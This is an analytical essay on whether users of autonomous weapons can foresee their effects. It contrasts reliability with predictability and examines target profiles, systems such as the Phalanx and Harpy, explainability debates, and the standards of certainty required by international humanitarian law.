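# Predictability and Reliability of Military AI: Can Users Be Reasonably Certain of a Weapon's Effects?

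## What an autonomous weapon leaves its user to foresee

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This definition depends only on function, so it excludes a remotely piloted drone whose operator picks every target, however advanced the aircraft, but includes some guns of the early 1980s, built long before modern artificial intelligence (AI). Armed forces value autonomous weapons because they can hit objects whose exact position commanders don't know, react faster than a crew and stay active over an area for a long time.

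When they activate an autonomous weapon, its users, from the commander who plans the attack to the operator who launches it, do not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where. They are still accountable for the strike under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which already applies to these weapons. Whether such weapons also need their own treaty is unresolved. A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave government experts two more years to work on the question, the Turkish news outlet Anews reported.

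### From activation to strike

Once activated, an autonomous weapon measures its surroundings with sensors, and a mechanism or computer compares the measurements with a target profile, the general description that sensor data must match before the weapon strikes. If they match and any other conditions built into the system hold, the weapon fires, explodes or dives to strike whatever produced the data, without a person examining the data first. *Target profiles* (2019), a paper by the British non-profit Article 36, calls this the "sensor-analysis-force process". Many landmines respond to weight, certain torpedoes to an acoustic signature, and some anti-armour munitions to the shape of a heat source.

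A pressure mine is the easiest case to follow because one spring determines its whole target profile. In Article 36's illustration, a load of more than 10 kg on an anti-personnel mine compresses the spring far enough to set off the charge. The designers meant it for enemy soldiers, but the profile covers anything that presses down with more than 10 kg, including farmers, children and goats. An anti-vehicle mine set at 150 kg has a narrower profile because fewer things weigh that much, but a school bus still matches it.

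Experts disagree about whether mines are autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats them as rudimentary ones. The international lawyer Aurel Sari excludes them in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) because a mine reacts to whatever disturbs it and does not choose between candidates. Either way, far more complex weapons share the mine's basic problem that the things matching the target profile only partly overlap with the things the user wants to hit.

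Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that targets the heat of vehicle engines. A commander who releases it to attack armoured vehicles where civilian cars also drive has to foresee strikes on the cars. Each would be a wrong engagement, meaning a strike on a person or object the user did not mean to attack, even though nothing had malfunctioned. Designers can tighten the target profile, but a very tight one fails to match real targets whose sensor readings are slightly off. Some mismatch always remains because a profile is a "simplification of reality", as Article 36's podcast episode *Target profiles and labels* puts it.

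### What the user can and cannot fix

A gunner who fires an ordinary artillery shell chooses a place and a time, believing the target will be there. The intelligence may be wrong or the shell may fall short, but the gunner knows where it is aimed. The user of an autonomous weapon instead chooses a kind of thing to strike. Article 36 describes this as the difference between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what".

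When activating the weapon, the user does not know which specific object will trigger a strike, where or when the strike will happen, or who will be nearby. If the weapon can strike repeatedly, the user also does not know how many strikes there will be. These details and the resulting harm make up the weapon's effects.

The user does set limits on the type of target, the area in which the weapon is active, how long it stays active and how many times it may strike. The type of target affects how often the target profile will match the wrong object. The ICRC says a merchant ship is unlikely to match the signature of a type of military submarine. It sees much more risk in a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, because civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape.

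The number of unintended targets a weapon encounters depends roughly on the area it covers multiplied by the time it is active. Suppose that objects which match the target profile, but which the user does not want to hit, appear at an average rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour. A weapon active over *A* square kilometres for *T* hours will encounter about *r* × *A* × *T* of them. If *r* is 0.01, a weapon that covers 100 square kilometres for two hours can be expected to encounter two such objects. Over 10 square kilometres for half an hour, the expected number drops to 0.05, or about one object in every twenty missions. These figures are invented, and real traffic is never spread so evenly, but the arithmetic shows why reducing the area and time makes such a difference. A cap on the number of engagements then limits how many of the encounters can end in a strike. Users will seldom have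 a figure for *r*, which depends on the place and the hour.

Armed forces now rely heavily on such limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and the results of anti-personnel mines were bad enough that most states banned them. The ICRC also says these limits are loosening as militaries invest in swarms and in weapons for a wider range of targets and situations.

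### Three systems at launch

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. It first went to sea in 1980. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment among the gun's automatic functions. Against missiles it fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so continuous fire would empty the magazine in about 20 seconds. The crew knows where the gun is and what it is there to shoot down, but not whether, when or from which direction a missile will come. They mainly have to foresee whether anything else nearby, such as a friendly aircraft, could move in a way that fits the gun's target profile. On the Block 1B version, they may also be able to track and identify targets by eye from control stations before engagement, according to the manufacturer's own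 description, RTX's *Last line of defense*.

Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Before launch, its users load a library of radar signals from hostile air defences and set the area where it will circle. The Harpy flies there, detects radar emissions and compares each one with the library. If one matches, it attacks without human approval, but it breaks off if the radar stops transmitting before impact. According to one account that Sari cites, it can search for two and a half hours.

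The Harpy's users can launch it without knowing where the radars are, which is much of its appeal. They know the type of emitter, the area and the contents of the library. Sari considers this a conservative form of autonomy because the weapon confirms its target by the hostile emission, the feature that makes the target lawful to attack. That is a fair point about the radar, but the emission does not show what is near it, since a radar beside an apartment block gives off the same signal as one in open desert.

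The third system is a drone that a pilot steers towards a target seen on camera. For the last few seconds it guides itself, using a model trained to recognise objects in images. Its user knows more than the users of the other two systems, including which vehicle is the target, which field it is in, and that the strike will come within seconds. The user must still foresee whether the model will keep tracking that vehicle or switch to one beside it. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that a person has already defined. The draft definition that the chair of the UN expert group circulated in June 2026 also excludes systems whose users determine the specific target or group of targets.

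A change in the user's instructions can turn a weapon that attacks an assigned target into one that attacks a type of target. Rafael's SPICE-250, a guided bomb with image recognition, normally receives its target from the pilot before release. Sari reports that, according to the manufacturer, whether the bomb may attack another target if it cannot find the first depends on the user's policy and rules of engagement, and automatic choice of a second target might be offered as an upgrade. A user who allowed this would be sending the bomb after a type of target, much as the Harpy's users do.

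| System | Particular target | Place of the strike | Time of the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | Unknown; any incoming object that fits the profile | Close to the ship | Any moment while the gun is active |
| Harpy loitering munition | Unknown; any radar whose signal is in the library | Anywhere in the loitering area | Any moment in the search, or never |
| Drone with trained guidance in the last seconds | Known; the pilot picked it | Known closely | Known to within seconds |
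| The same drone, free to pick a substitute | Unknown if it loses the first target | Anywhere its camera and remaining flight can reach | Any moment left in the flight |

### Written rules and trained models

People compiled the Harpy's profile as a list, but the drone's comes from a trained model, which changes what a user can find out beforehand.

With hand-written rules, engineers state the condition for a strike, such as more than 10 kg on the plate or a signal that matches a library entry to within a set tolerance. Anyone with access to the design can read the condition and ask what else in the area would meet it. To build a trained model, developers instead collect a large number of images, label the ones that show, say, a self-propelled gun, and run a procedure that adjusts the many numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down what a self-propelled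 gun looks like. The finished model responds to whatever patterns distinguished the images labelled as guns from the rest, which may be the barrel and the turret, or the churned mud that happened to surround the guns in the photographs.

Sari calls such patterns proxies, and notes that the weapon's reliability in confirming a target then depends on how closely the proxy matches the legally relevant property. Moyes (2019) lists factors that could make a weapon too complex to control and a candidate for prohibition. One is the use of machine learning to build the target profile in a way that leaves commanders not knowing the actual conditions for a strike.

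A weapon that follows written rules can still have effects its user cannot foresee. A mine's mechanism is easy to understand, but the soldier who buries it cannot know who will step on it three years later. With trained models, developers can freeze the model before the weapon enters service, so that it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. A model that keeps adjusting itself after activation may not, and the ICRC thinks a weapon built on one would probably be unlawful by nature.

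Much military AI only supports human decisions. The American Project Maven marks objects in video and satellite imagery for analysts, and Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. Sari and the ICRC don't class these systems as autonomous weapons, because a person makes at least one decision between their output and an attack. Someone can check the particular person or building a system recommends before the attack, if there is time, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon has no particular target to check. Sari acknowledges that in practice the human decision can be just a click of confirmation. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, want states to stop basing target recommendations on such systems until rules exist for them.

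### The rules behind the question

Three rules of IHL govern any attack, whatever the weapon. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilian objects or civilians taking no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, minimize civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

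All three call for a judgement about a target in its surroundings, and the user of an autonomous weapon has to form much of that judgement before knowing what the target or its surroundings will be. How much certainty the law requires is disputed. Consider a commander about to send a loitering munition over a valley for two hours. She knows what is in its target library, where it will circle and when it will stop, but not which radar will be transmitting or whether a family has pitched a tent next to it since the last reconnaissance flight. She may still feel sure because of test results, a recent map, the manufacturer's word or the success of the last ten launches. Some of these are better grounds for confidence than others, and feeling sure is not itself a ground. What would entitle her, or any user, to be confident of the weapon's effects?

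## How reliability differs from predictability

Reliability is how often a weapon works, while predictability is how well its user can say beforehand what it will do in a particular situation and with what effects. A commander can learn how often her loitering munition works from test results and ten successful launches. But she cannot learn from them which radar it will find over a particular valley, or whether a family is camping beside that radar. A weapon can be high in one and low in the other, so evidence of reliability cannot replace evidence of predictability.

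### What the two words measure

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines reliability as how consistently a weapon functions as intended, which is in effect a measure of how often it fails. The paper defines predictability as knowledge of how the weapon will function in any given circumstances of use, including the effects that will result.

A reliability figure measures how often a weapon performs a task over many uses, and it holds only for stated conditions and a stated time. If 98 out of 100 munitions find a test radar and detonate on it within two hours, their observed reliability at that task, on that range, is 98%. Predictability is how well a user can foresee the effects of a particular use, which depends on what the user knows about it. Two commanders with identical munitions can differ in how well they foresee the effects because only one of them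 has recently surveyed the target area.

A weapon can be predictable without being safe. For example, if a user knows that a bomb will also bring down the school next to its target, the user can predict the bomb's effects and has a reason not to drop it.

Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, told states at the UN talks on these weapons why they needed to consider predictability as well as reliability. Engineers had long judged weapons by reliability, which testing and field experience can establish to some degree for a mechanical device. He argued that reliability is no longer enough when software chooses among courses of action in surroundings its designers did not foresee. He also pointed out that only the laws of physics are absolutely predictable, so predictability comes in degrees and could in theory be stated as a probability.

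The ICRC further distinguishes between predictability in the narrow sense, which is knowing the process by which the system carries out its task, and in the broad sense, which is knowing the outcome of activating the system in a particular circumstance. It treats knowledge of the process as part of knowledge of the outcome, but a user can have either without the other. For example, a user can fully understand how a pressure mine works without knowing who will step on it.

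Conversely, people can sometimes foresee a result without understanding the steps that lead to it. The ICRC gives an example in its discussion of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to reach a goal that its developer has set. It compares the method to a drop of water landing on a mountain of unknown shape. An observer can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but not what route it will take, when it will arrive or what will happen on the way. For a weapon, this kind of prediction offers little reassurance, because harm done on the way is part of the outcome.

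According to the ICRC, predictability and reliability depend not only on the weapon but also on its environment, how it interacts with that environment and how complex its task is. An aircraft autopilot is easier to make predictable than a self-driving car, largely because it has less to react to in the sky. Extra sensors and more complex algorithms reduce predictability, even when the software follows fixed rules. Swarms reduce it further because each machine reacts to the others, and the group can behave in ways nobody designed.

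### Understanding, explaining and tracing

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defined the terms somewhat differently. According to Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Holland Michel distinguished two senses of predictability. The technical sense is the expectation that a system will act as its testing or training data would suggest. The operational sense is the user's ability to anticipate what the system will do in the field.

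Technical predictability differs from the ICRC's narrow sense of predictability, which concerns knowledge of the process by which a system works. A developer can establish technical predictability by showing that a trained model gives consistent answers on test images, without knowing how it arrives at any of them.

Holland Michel illustrates operational unpredictability with a drone that maps a network of tunnels, an example that Wood (2024) quotes at length in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. Even if the drone is exceptionally reliable and does just what its testers would expect, its users cannot know exactly what it will do, because they do not know what is in the tunnels. In Holland Michel's view, some operational unpredictability is therefore inherent in every autonomous system, even one that never fails. The amount varies with the task and the AI method, and every scenario is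 harder to anticipate with more complex systems.

He considers understandability alongside predictability, defining it as how well people can grasp why a system behaves as it does. He prefers this word to "explainability" because it covers the person as well as the machine. For example, an engineer may fully understand a system when the sergeant who launches it does not. The word also avoids suggesting that the machine is giving its reasons. Marijan reports his conclusion that responsible military use requires systems that are both highly understandable and highly predictable.

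Explainability is narrower and concerns whether people can obtain the reasons for a particular output, usually afterwards. The U.S. National Academies, whose account Marijan follows, distinguish this backward-looking explanation from display transparency, a real-time view of what the system is doing. Traceability is a weaker requirement than explainability, and an Israeli colonel whom Marijan quotes said it was sometimes enough for him. He wanted to understand and monitor the parts of the process that mattered, but did not need to know what every "neuron" in the network was doing.

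Suppose a drone with a trained model dives on a bus. With a good trace, investigators could recover the camera image, the model version and the score the model gave the bus. An explanation would show which features of the bus raised that score. But neither would have helped the user know, an hour earlier, that a bus would be on that road.

### Four weapons, and a fifth that works perfectly

Crossing reliability with predictability gives four combinations, and each has a plausible weapon.

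| | The user can foresee the effects | The user cannot foresee the effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | A ship's defensive gun on open sea, with no friendly or civilian aircraft in reach | A landmine that always detonates under the set weight, buried on a path |
| **Unreliable** | A munition with a known dud rate, fired at a known place | A weapon that keeps learning after launch and often errs |

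The gun's crew does not know whether or when a missile will come, but they can say what the gun will do if one does, and that its rounds and the wreckage will fall into empty water. Good predictability therefore doesn't require knowing every detail, as long as the user knows which outcomes are possible and none of them is unacceptable. If the ship moves under an airliner's route, the gun is just as reliable, but its effects are harder to predict.

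The ICRC uses the landmine as its example of a weapon that is reliable but, in the broad sense, unpredictable. It says the same of loitering weapons that attack radars, a type that includes the Harpy.

The user of the munition with a dud rate can plan for its failures. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a type of shell fail to explode and that the failures are independent. A battery that fires 200 of them should expect about 10 duds, and more than 95% of the time the number will be between 4 and 16. The gunners cannot predict which shells will fail, but they can work out how many to fire and roughly how many duds they will leave behind. The later effects of those duds are as unpredictable as a mine's, since a dud may lie in a field until a farmer's plough hits it.

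A weapon that continues to learn after launch may be neither reliable nor predictable. Developers of civilian systems usually finish training a model before they release it because, the ICRC notes, training a model while it is in use leads to more errors and failures. Learning after launch also means that the model in use is no longer quite the one that the testers examined. Frequent failures would make the weapon unreliable, and it would also be unpredictable because past failures are a poor guide to the next one.

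A weapon can strike the wrong thing without malfunctioning, and none of the four cases quite captures this. In an invented example, munitions search a road for tanks. Their recognition model classifies 95% of passing tanks and 2% of passing civilian vehicles as tanks, and there are enough munitions to strike all of these. On a road with 10 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, they will strike an average of 9.5 tanks and 0.2 civilian vehicles, so about one strike in fifty is wrong. On a road with 10 tanks and 500 civilian vehicles, they will strike an average of 9.5 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, so more than half of all strikes are wrong, even though every sensor, fuse and line of code works as designed on both roads.

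Whether this counts as unreliability depends on how the tester defines the weapon's function. The munitions are fully reliable on both roads if their function is to strike whatever matches the target profile, but unreliable on the second road if it is to strike only tanks. The ICRC's fuller definition of reliability is closer to the stricter wording, because it requires the absence of "unintended effects" as well as malfunctions. Under that wording, however, the reliability figure depends on the traffic as well as the weapon. A user can therefore learn little from a manufacturer's reliability figure of 98% unless the manufacturer also says what counts as a success, and where.

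### Shells and missiles are uncertain too

No one expects a gunner to know exactly where each shell will land. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) objects more generally to focusing on predictability. It argues that most modern weapons leave a gap in time and space between a person's decision and its impact, and that autonomous functions are added within that gap. It also argues that designers can make such weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, but that it is unclear what "predictability" would require and focusing on it is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes.

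A gunner cannot foresee that a child will run into the impact area while a shell is in the air, so a demand for complete predictability would rule out artillery as well as autonomous weapons. Armies have also caused a great deal of civilian harm with weapons whose effects they could foresee. More predictability would not have prevented that harm, but that does not mean users can do without predictability.

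The usual reply is that a shell's uncertainty follows a known distribution. Armies fire many test rounds, measure how they scatter around the aim point and calculate the radius *R* within which half of them land. If the scatter follows the standard bell curve equally in every direction, the chance that a shell lands farther than a distance *d* from the aim point is (1/2)^((*d*/*R*)²). With *R* at 50 metres, about 1 shell in 16 lands more than 100 metres away, 1 in 512 more than 150 metres, and only about 1 in 65,000 more than 200 metres. Real scatter is usually longer along the line of fire, and shell fragments travel some way, but the gunner can still work out how far civilians need to be from the target.

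An autonomous weapon's wrong engagements can fall on anything in the search area that resembles the target, rather than clustering around an aim point, so distance from the intended target does not protect anyone. It is also hard to predict what a trained model will mistake for the target. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes how small changes in a model's input can produce chaotic changes in its output, typically with no formal theory to guarantee its behaviour. The ICRC adds that testers of autonomous systems cannot know what percentage of the possible outputs they have tried. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) concludes that autonomous weapons carry a "qualitatively different degree of risk" from equivalent semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets a person selects.

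The reply is too broad if it covers every autonomous weapon. The errors of the ship's gun or the radar-hunting munition follow from a written rule, and an engineer can list the kinds of object that would satisfy it. The locations of those objects remain unknown, but better reconnaissance can narrow them down.

An artillery shell's measured scatter holds only for stated conditions, and a worn barrel or an inaccurate wind report will shift it. However, these influences are few, physical, and known to gunners. Their effects usually grow gradually, so a small error in the wind figure moves the impact point only slightly.

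Testers can estimate a trained model's error rate quite well, just as they can for shells, if they test it on a large random sample of the images it will process in use. The claim that its errors follow no known distribution therefore needs qualification. But nobody can draw a random sample of images from a battle that has not happened, and the measured rate may no longer apply when the real images differ from the test set. Errors may also be correlated. Shells from the same gun scatter independently around the aim point, whereas 100 drones running the same model may all make the same mistake about the same kind of bus.

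The objection therefore rules out demanding certainty, but it does not make the two kinds of weapon equivalent. A gunner can usually account for uncertainty by calculating a safe distance, whereas the user of a trained model that searches a populated area cannot make a comparable calculation unless someone has first shown that the test conditions resemble the place of use.

### Whether the user needs an explanation

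Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks explainable AI helps users much less than its supporters suppose. Explainable AI is a set of methods for making a model's outputs intelligible to people. The U.S. military research agency DARPA began a programme on it in 2016, on the view that if trained models are hard to predict because nobody knows what they respond to, explaining their outputs should help.

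Wood begins with the weapons now in service. Most contain no AI or only simple programs, so they have no opaque workings to explain. The user needs to know when such a weapon will work correctly and when it won't. A soldier can learn this in training without learning to design or repair the weapon, and Wood considers it enough for lawful and ethical use.

Among weapons that do contain opaque AI, he distinguishes those that operate unsupervised from those with a human supervisor. Nobody reads explanations while an unsupervised weapon is on its mission. Explanations prepared before launch would have to cover every angle, light level and temperature at which the weapon might encounter an object. The full list would be too long to use, and a shortened one might omit the combination that matters.

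A supervisor could read explanations as they arrive, but Wood thinks they may do harm. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a program produced heatmaps showing which parts of a dog photograph counted towards different labels. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same. An operator with seconds to decide could easily take such a map as a justification. Richer explanations would take longer to read and might require an engineer's training. Commanders might also come to treat explainability as a formality and give the system to people who barely know it.

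Wood prefers "handlers", people who train with a particular system until they know its habits, as a soldier does with a combat dog. No one can inspect a dog's reasons, but its handler can usually predict what it will do and when it is likely to misbehave. A psychologist who knows far more about dogs in general would predict that dog's behavior less well. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) extends the case for handlers, arguing that many existing systems may never become transparent and that models with explanations can be as opaque in practice as those without.

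Wood also responds to Holland Michel's example of a drone sent into tunnels. He replies that we could not say exactly what a soldier sent into the tunnels would do either, and that the question should be whether we can predict what will happen *given various inputs*. That is a sensible test of a system's design, but a pressure mine that explodes under more than 10 kg passes it. The user of an autonomous weapon has to foresee its effects, and so must also know which inputs the weapon is likely to receive where it is used. Elsewhere in the article, Wood sets a stricter and better standard, that combatants can predict how the weapon will function in the contexts where they plan to use it.

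His analogy with dogs also has a practical weakness. A handler works with one animal for years, while a loitering munition flies once and explodes, so its operator can become familiar only with earlier copies of the same model. Wallach warned that correcting an error or adding a feature in the software can change how a system behaves. What an operator learned from one version may therefore not hold for the next.

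Several writers hold that explanation still matters. Marijan accepts much of Wood's case but argues that, after a bad strike, investigators need some degree of explainability to establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person made a culpable decision. She adds that even a well-drilled team has to understand things like what the system's reported accuracy is based on. Article 36 goes further in a podcast episode, arguing that users who don't understand a system well enough will lose predictability too. Wood's example of dogs is evidence against that as a general rule, but the argument is more persuasive for a weapon used in surroundings where nobody has yet observed it working.

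Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, objects to opaque systems on legal grounds in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). To apply distinction, a commander must make an honest determination from the available facts, which is difficult without knowing the basis for the system's output. To judge proportionality, the commander must weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but cannot tell how an opaque system accounted for them. Precautions include verifying the target, which depends on knowing what information led the system to identify it. Secrecy and a lack of technical knowledge make systems opaque to many people, but Sullivan is more troubled by a mismatch between how neural networks operate and how humans think, which no amount of training would remove.

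His argument applies most directly to systems that recommend targets, because a commander receives their output and must decide how to interpret it. The user of an autonomous weapon never sees the output before the strike, so they must make their judgement before launch. Any useful explanation must therefore reach them by then and describe the model's general behaviour, perhaps as a plain list of what the weapon confuses with its targets.

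William Boothby, a retired British air commodore, asks whether good test results can make up for a missing explanation, a question that bears on both camps in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He worries that a system may reach right answers for wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. For example, a model might learn to find self-propelled guns by the churned mud around them. It could pass every test in which guns stand in mud and civilian vehicles stand on asphalt, and a handler who had only watched it in such places would trust it as well. An engineer with a good explanation of its outputs might notice that it was relying on the mud.

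This supports Wood's view that explanations mainly serve designers and troubleshooters, but it also shows that the user's predictions depend on those people's work. If nobody has examined why the model succeeds, its past successes justify less confidence than they appear to, however well the operator knows the machine. Boothby acknowledges that people also err for bad reasons, but he argues that others can usually identify, understand and learn from a person's mistake, whereas they may not find out what went wrong in an AI process in time, or at all.

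Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, with the required level set by the system's function and the likely consequences of an error. He does not conclude that the law forbids every weapon whose AI nobody can explain. National policy would set a threshold for each class of system, and testers would measure weapons against it. He thinks the threshold for uses of force in general would probably have to be high or very high. He suggests it may have to be ten on a scale of zero to ten for a state's decision to resort to force at all, or to use a nuclear weapon.

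## How much certainty the laws of war require

Boothby leaves the required level of trust to national policy, but IHL limits what that policy may allow. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The treaty has no article on predictability, so lawyers derive the requirement from its rules on attacks. They argue that these rules bind people, who cannot hand their duties to a machine, and require them to judge what an attack will do. Users need grounds for that judgement, so they cannot lawfully use a weapon in circumstances where they cannot anticipate and limit its effects.

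### From the treaty's rules to a duty to foresee

The clearest textual support for the claim that the rules bind people is that Article 57 addresses its main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At a workshop held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), all 27 legal experts from governments, international organisations and universities accepted that autonomous weapons may add to human decisions to use force but not replace them (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, 2023).

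Despite that agreement, the experts disagreed about how much of the work a commander may leave to software. According to Bruun and colleagues, nothing in IHL seems to prevent people from relying on autonomous functions to inform or carry out parts of their decisions. A few states and experts see no legal obstacle in principle to a weapon that computes elements of the expected military advantage or civilian harm. However, someone would first have to quantify those values, and the workshop did not settle how far in advance the law allows that.

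An earlier SIPRI report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), traces the disagreement to two views of what IHL requires. On the first, IHL regulates only effects, so an army may combine people and machines in any way that produces lawful effects. On the second, IHL also requires human evaluation, so an attack that struck only lawful targets could still be unlawful if nobody had made the necessary judgement. Under either view, someone has to predict the weapon's effects before the attack, whether to establish that they will be lawful or to make that judgement.

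The treaty's proportionality rule, in Article 51, is also based on the harm that an attack "may be expected to cause", and Article 57 requires planners not to launch an attack that would break this rule. Article 51 also prohibits attacks with a weapon that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as IHL requires.

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A hotel may qualify while troops are staying in it and lose that status when they leave. The user of an autonomous weapon must therefore foresee what the weapon will strike and whether that object will be a military objective at that moment. For this reason, the ICRC wants to limit the targets of these weapons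 to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The status of such objects changes less, although a tank's crew may be trying to surrender.

Even after launch, Article 57 obliges attackers to call off an attack once they can see that the target is civilian or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Some states conclude that a person must be involved in real time. According to Bruun and colleagues, Germany disagrees. It accepts an attack without further human intervention if the users have sufficient assurance that the activated weapon will behave foreseeably and lawfully, and it says a weapon may deactivate itself if necessary. Germany's reading makes predictability more important, because users who cannot correct a mistake later must rule it out beforehand. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty likewise calls for greater caution when an attacker has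 no direct view of the objective.

The remaining step, that a judgement needs grounds, is the least disputed, though people differ over what counts as grounds. The ICRC draws a comparison with guided bombs. A commander has to know whether a bomb uses a laser or GPS, because smoke can defeat laser guidance and false signals can defeat GPS, but need not be able to build the guidance system. For an autonomous weapon, the commander has to know about its sensors, its target profile and what else could trigger a strike. In the ICRC's view, a commander who activates the weapon without knowing whether objects other than enemy vehicles could trigger it would be launching an indiscriminate attack. On that reading, the attack would be unlawful even if the weapon happened to strike only enemy vehicles.

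### What counts as a specific military objective

Lawyers have traditionally read "specific military objective" as one person or object that the attacker has identified. The user of an autonomous weapon identifies a kind of object instead. Experts at SIPRI's workshop agreed that the phrase is narrower than a "goal" or a "mission" but agreed on little else. Some thought it could cover a class of objects, such as tanks of a certain type.

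Others pointed to a rule in Article 51 against area bombardment, which forbids attackers to treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. Bruun and colleagues note that this approach could outlaw a weapon programmed to attack several distinct targets in one mission. The rule only weakly supports such a broad conclusion. It covers towns and other places with a similar concentration of civilians, so it has little relevance to warships on the open sea. It is also aimed at attackers who bombard everything between the targets, and a munition that strikes one radar and then another does not bombard the area between them.

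The United States takes the broader view. It has told the UN expert group that a commander may use an autonomous function to engage specific targets that the commander did not know of at activation. Bruun and colleagues explain that, on this view, some unpredictability about when and where the weapon will strike is acceptable if the weapon stays within its target profile and a set area. Under the narrow reading, ordinary use of the Harpy would be unlawful, because its users launch it without knowing where the radars are. The broader reading fits existing practice better, but it makes the lawfulness of each strike depend heavily on the target profile and on what else in the area matches it.

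States also disagree about what counts as one attack, which affects how much a user must foresee. The United States says that firing a weapon once may be only part of an attack, and that merely activating a system may not be an attack. Some of the workshop's experts replied that every shot is an attack. The ICRC treats each engagement of a person or object as a separate attack that begins at activation, when the user can still make a judgement. On this view, the user must consider every strike the weapon could make anywhere in the area while it is active.

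Suppose a user is 99% sure that each of 20 strikes will be lawful, and that any errors are independent. The chance that all 20 will be lawful is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82%. The user has to justify 99% certainty if the legal test applies to each strike, or 82% if it applies to the whole mission.

Whether the strikes count as one attack or several also affects proportionality. If they are separate attacks, the user cannot automatically justify the harm from one by the military value of the others. The ICRC allows users to take the wider operation into account when the strikes belong together, for example when several munitions attack the radars of a single air-defence system, but otherwise each strike needs its own justification.

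### How sure is sure enough

As Bruun and colleagues point out, IHL sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum accuracy for recognising targets. It also doesn't specify how predictable a weapon must be. States seem to agree that users don't need absolute certainty. Some states and experts have proposed that users be "reasonably certain" or "sufficiently certain" of a weapon's effects, or have "sufficient assurance" of them. The United States asks for a good-faith assessment of the information available at the time.

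The best-known judicial test also has no numerical threshold. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, the trial judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

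This test is stricter than good faith. A commander who honestly trusts a munition but never reads its test report may be acting in good faith, but is not making reasonable use of the available information. The test is harder to apply to new weapons, however. Judges can ask what a reasonable artillery officer expects from a shell because armies have fired shells for centuries. A newly trained recognition model has no such history, and officers who have never seen it fail may all trust it without good reason.

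The treaty's rules on doubt look stricter. Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. The ICRC's 1987 commentary says that even "slight doubt" during target identification obliges a commander to seek more information. Britain's 2004 military manual applies the presumption about people only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

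The commentary concerns when to keep checking and the British manual concerns when to hold fire, so they conflict less than they seem to. The U.S. Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* used to say that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. Under its July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. None of these texts expresses the acceptable level of doubt as a percentage.

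These rules are hard to apply to autonomous weapons because they depend on someone having a particular person or object in mind. At activation, the user can only consider whether anything civilian is likely to match the target profile. Later, when the sensors pick up something ambiguous, the user may not be watching. The weapon cannot then gather more information in the way the commentary requires, unless its designers built it to take another look or to break off. Users therefore have to resolve slight doubts before launch or choose a weapon that holds fire when its readings are unclear.

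The invented munitions that mistake 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks show why the missing number matters. With 500 civilian vehicles on the road, at least one wrong strike is practically certain. With only 10, the chance is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) if the errors are independent. The ICRC says it is indiscriminate to activate a weapon against military vehicles where civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes. That plainly rules out using the munitions on the busy road, but lawyers could argue either way about the quieter one.

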